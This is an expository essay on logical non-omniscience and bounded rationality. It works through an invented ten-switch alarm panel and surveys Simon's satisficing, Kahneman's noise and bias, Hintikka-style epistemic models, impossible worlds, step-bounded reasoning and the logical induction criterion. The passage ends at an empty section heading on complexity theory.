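# Logical non-omniscience and bounded rationality as sources of error in judging complex systems

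## Why having the facts is not enough

Logical non-omniscience means not knowing everything that follows from what one already knows. This is true of every person and every computer. Bounded rationality is the closely related idea that people, firms and machines judge and choose with limited time, memory and computation, and that a theory of how well they reason has to account for those limits. Philosophers have written mainly about logical omniscience, while economists and psychologists have written mainly about bounded rationality. Both ideas help explain how someone can have every relevant fact about a system and still misjudge what it will do.

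### A panel with ten switches

An invented case isolates the mistake. A control panel has ten switches, each either on or off, and one alarm. While the panel is in working order, twelve rules hold:

1. If the alarm sounds, switch 1 is on.
2. If switch 9 is on, switch 5 is off.
3. If switch 2 is on, switch 4 is on.
4. If switch 7 is on, switch 8 is off.
5. If switch 6 is on, switch 10 is on.
6. If switch 1 is on, switch 2 or switch 3 is on.
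7. If switch 8 is on, switch 2 is off.
8. If switch 3 is on, switch 7 is on.
9. If switch 5 is off, switch 6 is on.
10. If the alarm sounds, switch 10 is off.
11. If switch 4 is on, switch 5 is off.
12. If switch 8 is off, switch 9 is on.

Can the alarm ever sound? Each rule is easy to understand, and yet few readers could answer at a glance.

The answer is no. Suppose the alarm sounds. Then switch 1 is on (rule 1), switch 10 is off (rule 10), and either switch 2 or switch 3 is on (rule 6). If switch 2 is on, then 4 is on, 5 is off, 6 is on and 10 is on (rules 3, 11, 9 and 5). If switch 3 is on, then 7 is on, 8 is off, 9 is on and 5 is off (rules 8, 4, 12 and 2), so 6 and 10 are on as before. Either way, switch 10 would have to be both on and off. The argument doesn't use rule 7, but nobody could know that beforehand. A patient reader could also try all 1,024 settings of the switches, but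 a panel with thirty switches would have more than a billion.

Someone who reads the twelve rules and concludes that the alarm can sound has not worked out their consequences. Other people might misjudge the panel for different reasons. Without rule 5, the alarm can sound with switches 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 on and the rest off, so a reader whose copy lacks that rule and who reaches the same conclusion has reasoned correctly from incomplete facts. An engineer might prove that the alarm must stay silent but never think of a short circuit that would ring it whatever the switches do. This is called unawareness. The engineer has no opinion about a short circuit, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

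Motives are the remaining source of misjudgement, and the hardest to isolate. A salesman may say that the alarm works because he wants to sell it. But a motive can also affect when someone stops reasoning. An inspector who hopes to report a silent panel might follow the route through switch 2, reach the contradiction and stop without trying switch 3. An observer could not distinguish this from fatigue without changing what the inspector stands to gain while keeping the rules and the time allowed the same.

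### Knowing and working out

A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that most formal models of judgement and decision assume such a reasoner, and describes the assumption as psychologically unrealistic but technically hard to avoid. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, give an example of how real people differ. A host may know that 113 guests came to the ball without knowing that the number of guests is prime. Since 113 is prime in every possible state of the world, the host's ignorance is not about which state is the actual one.

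Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from facts one already has. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in the 1960s that it fits badly with the standard theory of probability. In a passage reprinted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any such theory would lead to paradox.

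Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience*, a philosopher's blog post, that people can have the facts they need and still fail to use them. His best example is a blunder at chess. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend explains that the bishop can go there, that the player must then do one of two things, and that each of them loses. The player already knew how the bishop moves and where it stood. Schwarz concludes that the problem is access to information, not ignorance. He grants that easier cases may be different, since a person who wonders whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may only be unsure what the word means. He adds that people can typically put two or three facts together and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. The panel is a fair match for this description, since the route through switch 2 needs seven rules and the route through switch 3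 needs nine. People who fail to work out the digit may therefore have a problem of access too, rather than simply lacking a fact.

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. If a reader has a credence of 0.3 that the alarm can sound and 0.8 that it can never sound, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.7 corrects the sum, but the reader is still incoherent if they are certain of all twelve rules. It is a contradiction for the alarm to sound while all twelve rules hold, and the laws of probability assign 0 to any contradiction. To be coherent, a reader who is certain of the rules would have to give the alarm 0 rather than 0.3, and full coherence would require recognizing every such contradiction, which takes logical omniscience.

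Calibration, the match between stated credences and how often the claims prove true, is much easier to achieve than coherence. Suppose someone looks at a hundred different panels, gives a credence of 0.7 each time that the alarm is silent, and is right about seventy of them. That person is perfectly calibrated, but may not have solved a single panel and may only have known that about seven in ten panels of this make are silent. A limited reasoner can therefore hope for calibration even when coherence is unachievable, but a good calibration record is weak evidence that the person understands any one of the systems.

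### Simon and the good-enough option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows his options, has settled preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

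Limited information and limited computation are different handicaps, and Simon's proposal covers both. His discussion of chess isolates limited computation, because both players can see every piece. Every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but a player often cannot tell which, and can sort positions only into rougher classes such as "clearly won" or "won or drawn". Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. In two such positions that he tried, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred, because he looked for a good move instead of the best one. In this method, the player picks out some positions that are clearly won, searches for a move that leads to one of them whatever the opponent replies, and plays the first such move found.

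A year later Simon called this satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough. In another of his examples, a man selling a house receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before the next arrives. To compute the best price at which to accept, he would need to know the probability of every offer on every future day. A real seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts. Simon suggested more generally that the standard for "good enough" rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

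Satisficing is sensible, but it leaves some options unexamined. Simon distinguished the options objectively open to a chooser from the smaller set that the chooser considers, and noted that a failure to find anything satisfactory may set off a search for further options. A satisficer who finds a reassuring argument early therefore has a reason to stop, and will miss anything outside the set already considered. This may not matter much when choosing a chess move, since any winning move will do, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a system is safe, because one overlooked route to failure is enough to make the judgement wrong.

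### Scatter and direction

Errors of judgement come in two forms that call for different remedies. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, illustrates them with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. This is bias, and the team's next shot will probably land near the others. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre, which is noise and makes the next shot very hard to predict.

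The bias of a group's estimates is the average of their errors, and the noise is the standard deviation of those errors, or their typical spread around that average. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that this equation was trivial but extremely important. Suppose a job will take 100 days, and four planners all estimate 120. Their bias is 20, their noise is 0, and their mean squared error is 400. Four other planners estimate 80, 80, 120 and 120. Their bias is 0, their noise is 20, and their mean squared error is also 400, so the two groups are equally inaccurate. But an outsider can say which way the next estimate is likely to be wrong only for the group that agreed, and can correct it by subtracting 20 days. A single estimate from the divided group can't be corrected this way because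 it is as likely to be too low as too high, though averaging all four would help.

An outsider can measure the noise, but not the bias, without knowing the true answer. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at targets from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. In one example from the interview, executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent on the same case. The actual difference was around 55 per cent, which could be measured without knowing the correct premium.

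Limited reasoning can produce either noise or bias, depending on what reasoners fall back on when they run out of time. Readers who guess about the panel will produce noise. Readers who assume that manufacturers do not fit useless alarms will produce bias, because they will all lean towards "yes".

### Holding the facts fixed

An experimenter can distinguish errors of reasoning from other errors by holding the facts fixed, varying the description, the time allowed or the computation done, and checking whether the judgement changes. For the panel, one group could get the twelve rules in the order above and another group the same rules in the order of the proof. A logically omniscient reader would give the same answer to both lists. If more people answer correctly with the rearranged list, a missing rule cannot explain the errors made with the original list.

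Comparing the answers of two groups that have the same facts can detect an error even when no one knows the right answer. If the answers are incompatible, at least one group is wrong, but the comparison alone does not show which.

People's judgements also vary from day to day, even when the facts stay the same. Kahneman and his co-authors cite software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, and whose estimates differed by 71% on average. An experimenter who changes the wording therefore has to show that answers shift by more than they would have without the change. New wording can also change the information people have. If a doctor lists a rare complication by name, the patient may reasonably infer that it deserves attention. Consistent judgement proves little either, since a reader who answers "yes" to every panel will give the same answer however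 the rules are arranged.

A shift in judgement does not mean that anyone was foolish. A reader who says 0.3 after ten seconds and 0 after an hour's work has used both periods sensibly. By this test, the early error came from unfinished reasoning. Whether the reasoning was worth finishing depends on the stakes, as Savage's bet on pi shows.

### Many parts, feedback and delay

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system complex, roughly, when it has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, writes that even with correct premises "it may be very difficult to discover what they imply". He gives the example of the weather, where the equations of the atmosphere are known but it takes a computer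 to work out what they imply for vast numbers of interacting variables.

Simon's 1962 paper describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time either man adds a part, the reader has all the facts needed to work out how much longer Tempus takes to finish a watch. Simon's answer is about four thousand times as long, which is far more than most people would guess, but the correct figure is about two thousand. Simon assumed that Hora adds an average of five parts in each attempt at a unit, when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. The error does not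 affect his argument, which concerned the speed of evolution, but it shows that a leading student of complexity could be wrong by a factor of two on a puzzle with only three numbers.

The parable also contains feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause. The more customers liked Tempus's watches, the more of them telephoned, and the fewer watches he finished. Delay makes feedback harder to judge. A bather who turns up the hot tap, feels no change and turns it up further gets scalded when the hot water arrives. Sterman (2002) reports in *All Models are Wrong* that research has found feedback and time delays to be highly counterintuitive and poorly understood. The panel's rules all hold at the same moment, so it has neither feedback nor delay, but it is still difficult.

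Each kind of evidence about these errors has its own weakness. Mathematical models of limited reasoners, and results about how hard problems are to compute, establish what no reasoner with given resources can do, but they don't measure how far real people fall short. Controlled experiments can apply the fixed-facts test directly, but only with small tasks and low stakes. Inquiries into failed risk assessments in engineering and finance cover large systems and heavy losses, but missing facts, poor reasoning and financial interests often occur together in those cases. Expert beliefs about mathematics avoid the problem of missing facts, because a conjecture proved from the usual axioms always followed from premises every expert had. Forecasts and surveys about AI can show whether a change of wording moves expert opinion, but where the predicted events have not yet happened, nobody can check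 in which direction the experts are wrong.

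## Formal models of belief without logical omniscience

A reader may know all twelve of the panel's rules and still not know that the alarm must stay silent. The standard mathematical model of knowledge, which the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, cannot represent such a reader. In this model, a possible world is a complete way things might be, and a person knows a claim if it is true in every world she cannot rule out. For example, a woman who has just looked out of the window and seen no rain can rule out the worlds in which it is raining now, but not those in which it rains tomorrow. She therefore knows that it is dry but not that it will stay dry.

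It takes three lines to show that such a person knows every consequence of what she knows:

1. Suppose that she knows A. Then A is true in every world she cannot rule out.
2. Suppose that A entails B. Then B is true in every world in which A is true.
3. So B is true in every world she cannot rule out, which means that she knows B.

She also knows every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all worlds. For the panel, a world is one setting of the ten switches and the alarm, so there are 2,048 worlds. A reader who knows the rules has excluded every world that breaks one. The alarm is silent in all the remaining worlds, so in Hintikka's model she knows it is silent as soon as she knows the rules.

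Assuming that agents are logically omniscient does no harm for many purposes, but *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, gives examples where it does, including one from computer security. Some codes are safe only because an attacker cannot find the factors of a very large number. The number may be public, and its factors follow from arithmetic, so an attacker in Hintikka's model already knows them. The model therefore implies that these codes offer no protection.

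### Four repairs

The crudest fix is to list, for each world, the sentences the person knows there. The list can contain any sentences, so it may include "switch 1 is on and switch 2 is on" but leave out "switch 1 is on". Because such a list can describe any pattern of knowledge, it doesn't explain why a person knows some sentences and not others.

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed keeping Hintikka's condition and adding another, that the person must be aware of the claim. This handles the engineer who never thought of a short circuit, but not a reader who is considering whether the alarm can sound. She is aware of the possible answer "never", and that answer is true in every world she cannot rule out, so she still counts as knowing it in the model. A modeller can avoid this only by declaring her unaware of a claim she is considering. "Aware" then means "has worked out", and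 the modeller again has to list the claims she has worked out.

Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, replaces the list with a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for a given claim. The person knows the claim if the answer is "Yes". The procedure is sound if it returns "Yes" only for claims that are true in every world she considers possible, and "No" only for claims that are false in at least one of them. A sound procedure that stops after applying six rules would return "?" for the panel. This is the closest of the four repairs to bounded rationality, because the model includes computation. But the modeller has to find out which procedure people use, and the definition also allows a procedure that returns "?" for every claim.

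In 1975, Hintikka repaired his model by adding impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic but look possible to someone with limited powers of reasoning. A world where all twelve rules hold and the alarm sounds is impossible in this sense. If a reader cannot yet rule it out, the model correctly implies that the reader does not know the alarm is silent.

It is difficult to specify what else is true in an impossible world. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, discuss two policies. A modeller can require impossible worlds to obey some weaker system of logic, but then the person believes everything that follows from her beliefs in that system, which no real person does. Or the modeller can impose no requirements at all. The person can then be certain that it is raining and doubt that it is raining or snowing, and the model doesn't represent her ability to reason.

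These four repairs look very different but are equally powerful in one sense. For any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the facts are as described and the person knows exactly the sentences on the list. Halpern and Pucella review the proof, which depends on a trick. In the awareness model, the person considers no worlds possible, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and the modeller uses awareness to limit what she knows to the chosen list. In the impossible-worlds model, she considers just one world possible, an impossible one where only the listed sentences are true.

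The equivalence fails if the person must consider at least one logically possible world. In the awareness and impossible-worlds models, everything she knows must then be true in that world, so she cannot know both a claim and its negation. Models based on lists or procedures don't have this restriction, because they don't use worlds to determine what she knows.

The approaches also differ in the probabilities they allow. The worlds in an awareness model are all logically possible, so equivalent sentences always have the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella show that with impossible worlds, the only general restriction on a single probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. The reader in the earlier example has a credence of 0.3 that the alarm can sound and 0.8 that it never can. A modeller can represent her by giving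 0.2 to worlds where only the first claim is true, 0.7 to worlds where only the second is true, and 0.1 to an impossible world where both are. An awareness model can't represent her, whatever she is aware of, because her two credences add up to 1.1. Impossible worlds are therefore the natural starting point for modelling incoherent credences.

### The step that goes missing

One compromise would let a person miss distant consequences of her beliefs but not trivial ones. Every world she considers possible, even a logically impossible one, would have to follow the simplest rules of logic. For instance, if "A and B" is true in such a world, then A is true there too.

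Skipper and Bjerring show that a person who considers only worlds that respect every trivial inference is still logically omniscient. If A entails B, a proof leads from A to B in small, trivial steps. In an impossible world where A is true and B is not, at least one of those steps must have true premises and a conclusion that is not true, so the world breaks a trivial rule. A world that respects every trivial step therefore respects all of logic.

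Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, argues that the problem arises even without possible worlds. A rational person seems to know the trivial consequences of what she knows, but she certainly does not know all the consequences. Yet every consequence can be reached by a chain of trivial steps, so if she does not know one, there must be a step in the chain whose premises she knows and whose conclusion she does not. Wherever we place that failure, we appear to imply that she is irrational.

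Inattention is one possible explanation for why a person fails to believe an obvious consequence of her beliefs. Her mind may wander halfway through a proof, so that she never writes down the next line. Jago replies that we believe many things we never spell out, such as that the world will not end before next week. A fair test of such beliefs is whether the person would agree if asked, provided she was sincere and paying attention, and she would then agree to the next line of the proof.

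David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested instead that beliefs are held in separate fragments. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because he used different beliefs on different occasions. Jago accepts that this happens often, but denies that it explains every missed consequence. A student may join all her premises into one long sentence, believe it, and still miss some of its consequences. Fragmentation can't explain this, because she holds the premises as a single belief. The panel example supports Jago, since learning to recite the twelve rules as one sentence would not tell anybody whether the alarm can sound.

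Jago compares the problem with vagueness. Taking three sweets from a box at a party is not greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can name the smallest greedy number. Similarly, he argues, there is a trivial step at which a person's knowledge fails, but it is never determinate which step that is. We can therefore say that she missed a trivial consequence, but never which one. This preserves the idea that rational people do not clearly overlook trivial things. To predict mistakes, however, we would also need to know how long a chain of inferences must be before a reasoner is likely to miss a step, which Jago's answer does not provide.

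### Certainty about theorems

The same problem arises for credences. The usual way to make credences coherent is to divide a total of 1 among the possible worlds and add up the shares of the worlds where a claim is true to get the credence in that claim. A theorem is true in every world, so its credence is 1. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so the credence in B can't be lower than the credence in A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Logical Induction*. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is a 7, so a coherent person must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

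The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent credences expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together lose money whatever happens. The reader with credences of 0.3 and 0.8 would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the alarm can sound, and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it never can. She would spend $1.10 and collect $1. A bookmaker who has worked out from the panel that the alarm can never sound could take more from her by selling her the 30-cent ticket repeatedly. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, she would have to know as much logic as the best of them, and so be logically omniscient.

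In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking tried to make the standard more realistic. On Skipper and Bjerring's account, a claim is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false, and A personally entails B if "A and not B" is not personally possible. Hacking requires credences to be coherent only with respect to personal entailment. A reader who has not solved the panel may have a credence of 0.3 that the alarm can sound, but must drop it to 0 once she sees the contradiction. Hacking adjusted the betting argument to match, so that we can fault a person for losing to a bookmaker who knows no more logic than she does, but not for losing to a logically omniscient one.

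Hacking refused to require even the simplest inferences, because he saw that such requirements lead back to omniscience. As a result, almost nobody counts as irrational by his standard. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that people count as rational on this view as long as they are unaware of any incoherence. Someone who has never noticed that "the alarm can sound" and "the alarm can never sound" exclude each other may keep her probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for them, and a bookmaker who reasons no better than she does will not notice the conflict either.

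Daniel Garber relaxed omniscience in 1983 for a different purpose, to solve the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When general relativity explained the shift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Yet someone who is already certain of a fact cannot raise her credence in a theory by learning that fact again. Garber answered that physicists had instead learned that the theory entails the fact. He treated "the theory entails the fact" as a sentence with no internal structure that can have any credence between 0 and 1.

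Suppose that a physicist gives a new theory a credence of 0.2. She thinks the probability that it entails the known shift is 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. If she then works out, without making any new observation, that the theory does entail the shift, her credence in the theory should rise to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 0.4.

Garber reduced the demands on a reasoner by limiting her credences to sentences relevant to the problem. But she must still be certain of every truth in that small language that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and Eells noted that some of these truths are extremely complicated. This is a serious limitation in the case of the panel. Its rules use only those words and eleven simple sentences, one for each switch and one for the alarm, so Garber's reasoner solves it instantly.

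### Counting the steps

Hacking and Garber both tried to describe competence as a condition on the credences a person has at one moment. Skipper and Bjerring argue from the failure of these attempts that it is better to describe what she could come to believe by reasoning. They give each person a set of inference rules and a number, n, of inference steps she can perform. A claim is within her reach if she can derive it in at most n steps. For example, deriving A from "(A and B) and (A and B)" takes two steps, so someone whose n is 1 cannot reach it.

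Unlike entailment, derivability within n steps is not transitive. If B is n steps from A, and C is n steps from B, then C may be 2n steps from A, which is too far. This keeps the account from collapsing into omniscience. At any moment the person may have missed even a trivial consequence, so the account represents her state with unrestricted impossible worlds. When she reasons, each impossible world is replaced by a fuller one that may also contain sentences derivable from the
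original within n steps. The new world inherits the original's probability.

The main theorems guarantee that a reasoner can reach certain credences, rather than requiring that she already have them. If she can derive B from A within n steps, and her credence in A is x, then she can reason her way to a credence of at least x in B. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain can become at least 70 per cent confident of rain or snow. If she can prove a claim without premises in n steps, she can become certain of it. As n grows without limit, everything that a coherent reasoner must believe comes within her reach, provided her rules are sound and complete.

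The account cannot use the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B, because in an impossible world A and B may each be true while "A and B" is not. Skipper and Bjerring replace it with a definition that counts the worlds where A and B are both true, and recover Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that the account covers what a person can infer but not what she ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that nobody ought to draw every inference within reach, because she would fill her head with trivia. Which inferences are worth making depends on how much computation they take, and a later section covers theories of that kind.

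A more serious problem is that n measures the length of a proof and ignores how hard it is to find. Listing the panel's rules in the order the proof uses them leaves the shortest proof the same length, so if the answer is within n steps for readers of one list, it is within n steps for readers of the other. If the reordered list helped, the number of steps could not explain why. Skipper and Bjerring do not offer their measure as a description of human psychology, and they say that other measures, such as time, would serve as well. But on their account a person can still reach any conclusion that has a short enough proof, and the hard part of the panel is that nobody knows at the start which rules the proof will need.

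### A market in sentences

Hacking's idea of a fair bookmaker proved more successful. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later formalized it. They asked how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical claims before it has proofs, and how it should revise them from day to day, rather than what a limited person knows.

Each day, the reasoner assigns a probability to each sentence in a finite list. These probabilities serve as prices. If a sentence has a probability of 0.5 on day n, anyone may buy or sell a share in it that day for 50 cents. The share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow and reliable source also publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

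The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader produces a plan that specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The time an efficient trader takes to produce its plan for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such a trader can be extremely simple. For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It can profit from any difference in price without information about what the sentence means.

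Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader's success by the value of its holdings in every world that the published theorems do not yet rule out. These worlds must respect the meanings of words like "and" and "not", but they may include false arithmetic statements that nobody has yet refuted. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all such worlds, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. The trader may show a loss until the proof appears, but from then on it gains 50 cents every day without end, so it exploits the market.

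A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. This criterion weakens the older rule against Dutch books, which requires protection against every possible bookmaker, including those who know all of logic. Hacking wanted protection only against the bettor's equals but had no way to define that group. The logical induction criterion defines it as all programs that run in a limited time, whether or not anyone has written them.

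### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer can meet this standard, even though there are infinitely many efficient traders, by constructing an algorithm in three parts.

The first part sets prices against a single trader whose plan it can inspect. It uses a rule that adjusts any set of prices by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a share only if it costs a full dollar and sells one only if the price is zero, so it cannot make a profit in any world. A computer may not be able to write such prices exactly, but it can search for fractions close enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore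 no more than a dollar over all days.

The definition of a trader requires continuous plans because Brouwer's theorem applies only if small changes in price produce small changes in trade. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at or above it would leave no stable price, but a trader that moves continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

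The second part of the algorithm limits a trader's losses to a given budget. It scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past the budget in a world not yet ruled out, and stops the trader once the money is gone.

The third part combines all the efficient traders into a single firm. On day n, the firm runs the first n programs on an endless list and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders from the copy of program k with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, then adds up the results. With these weights, the firm can lose at most two dollars in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The firm would then exploit the market as well, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most two dollars on the others.

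Each day the algorithm works out the firm's plan, then uses the first part to set prices that limit the firm's lifetime gains to at most a dollar. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a simple trader could make unlimited money from the defect.

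The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that every theorem has a price of 1, every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when A and B are mutually exclusive. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

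A reasoner could become certain of every theorem in the limit just by pricing each sentence at 0 until its proof came out, and Abram Demski published an algorithm in 2012 that achieves full coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues' work is new in how soon the prices become accurate. If a fast program can write down an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on input n might take until long after day n, but for large enough n, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to a dollar by day n. If such prices kept dropping well below a dollar, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share and waiting for the program to finish.

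"Logical Induction" compares this with G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who produced formulas faster than anyone could prove them. After checking enough of the formulas, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one. Similarly, if a fast program produced ever-larger panels without end, and every alarm was silent, the price on day n of silence for panel n would approach a dollar as n grew, even if no one had solved that panel. A good price, like good calibration, may rest on the maker's record rather than insight into the wiring.

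When no efficient program can find a pattern in a sequence of claims, their prices approach the overall frequency of true claims. For example, the nth claim might be that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the positions growing far too quickly for the digits to be computed in time. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. This is also the commonsense price for the person in Savage's example, who has to bet on a digit before computing it.

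The prices also reflect relations between sentences early. If exactly one of three claims is true in every case, their prices add up to nearly a dollar long before anyone can tell which one is true. If exactly three of seven claims are true, the total approaches three dollars.

Among the sentences to which a logical inductor assigns probabilities near 0.8, the proportion that are true must approach 0.8 if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where calibration fails to converge. One sentence depends on whether some unpredictable digit of pi is even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and each later group is ten times larger. The correct probability for each sentence is 0.5 until somebody can compute the digit. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences that are either all true or all false, so a reasoner with sensible probabilities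 can look badly calibrated for a very long time. People who judge the risks of many similar systems are in a comparable position when one hidden fact decides all the cases.

A stronger theorem concerns bias. It applies to any subset of the sentences that an efficient program could select, even by looking at the prices. If the proportion of true sentences in that subset converges, and the average difference between price and truth value also converges, then the average difference converges to zero. A logical inductor may therefore go on making scattered errors, but it cannot keep erring in a direction that an efficient program could have detected, at least where frequencies are stable.

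Today's prices also approach the average of the later prices the reasoner expects. An engineer breaks this rule if she says that a bridge is probably safe but expects another week of calculation to lower her confidence, because she should already have lowered it by the average drop she expects.

### What the theorems leave open

The logical induction algorithm is very slow. Each day it has to search through possible sets of prices for one that defeats a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal and do not intend it for practical use. It has twelve of the seventeen features that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and one of the other five is incompatible with some of those twelve. The missing features include efficiency and the ability to concentrate on a question that matters for a decision.

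Another difficulty, besides speed, is that the theorems about prices on day n hold only when n is large enough, and they do not give the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every theorem and every level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a date after which the theorem's price will always be above that level. Such a formula would make it possible to decide whether any sentence has a proof, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can do in general. A program could search for a proof of the sentence while also checking, for each level, whether the price is ever below that level after the date the formula gives. If the sentence has a proof, the first search will find it. If it has none, its final price is below a dollar, so the second search will eventually find a level that the price fails to stay above.

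A further theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the 23rd day are changed to zero, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one day of bad prices. The same is true of any finite number of days. The criterion therefore does not restrict anybody's credence in a single claim on a single date.

The theory also barely covers some kinds of reasoning. In 1993, a mathematician could reason sensibly about whether certain curves would exist if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, strict logic allows anything to follow from that assumption. A logical inductor may well assign sensible prices to such questions before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees it. They also don't claim to fully solve Garber's problem of old evidence. Einstein had to invent a theory that fitted Mercury's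 orbit, whereas their algorithm finds patterns by trying every efficient program in turn.

In 1991, Stalnaker raised a more general doubt by asking what purpose it serves to idealize reasoners as logically omniscient. A physicist may ignore friction if it has little effect on the result. But a logically omniscient being has no use for deductive reasoning, so a theory of such beings leaves out what a theory of reasoning should describe.

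Skipper and Bjerring partly answer this. They hold that ideals of belief deserve study for their own sake, as moral and political ideals do, but they agree that the omniscient ideal is the wrong tool for studying people with limited reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues change the ideal instead. Their reasoner improves by thinking, and its standard of success is defined in terms of limited opponents. Stalnaker's question still applies, since their reasoner needs endless time. In reply, they cite as a precedent the ideal method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run it, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

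That is a fair defence of logical induction as a source of methods, but a much weaker defence of the criterion as a standard for judging real people. Any finite record of an engineer's credences, however foolish, would meet the criterion if it were continued with the prices of a logical inductor. No finite record can therefore show that an engineer, a bank or a computer has violated it. Finding fault with an actual judgement requires a standard that applies after a definite amount of work on a definite problem.

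## What complexity theory says about the difficulty of judgement

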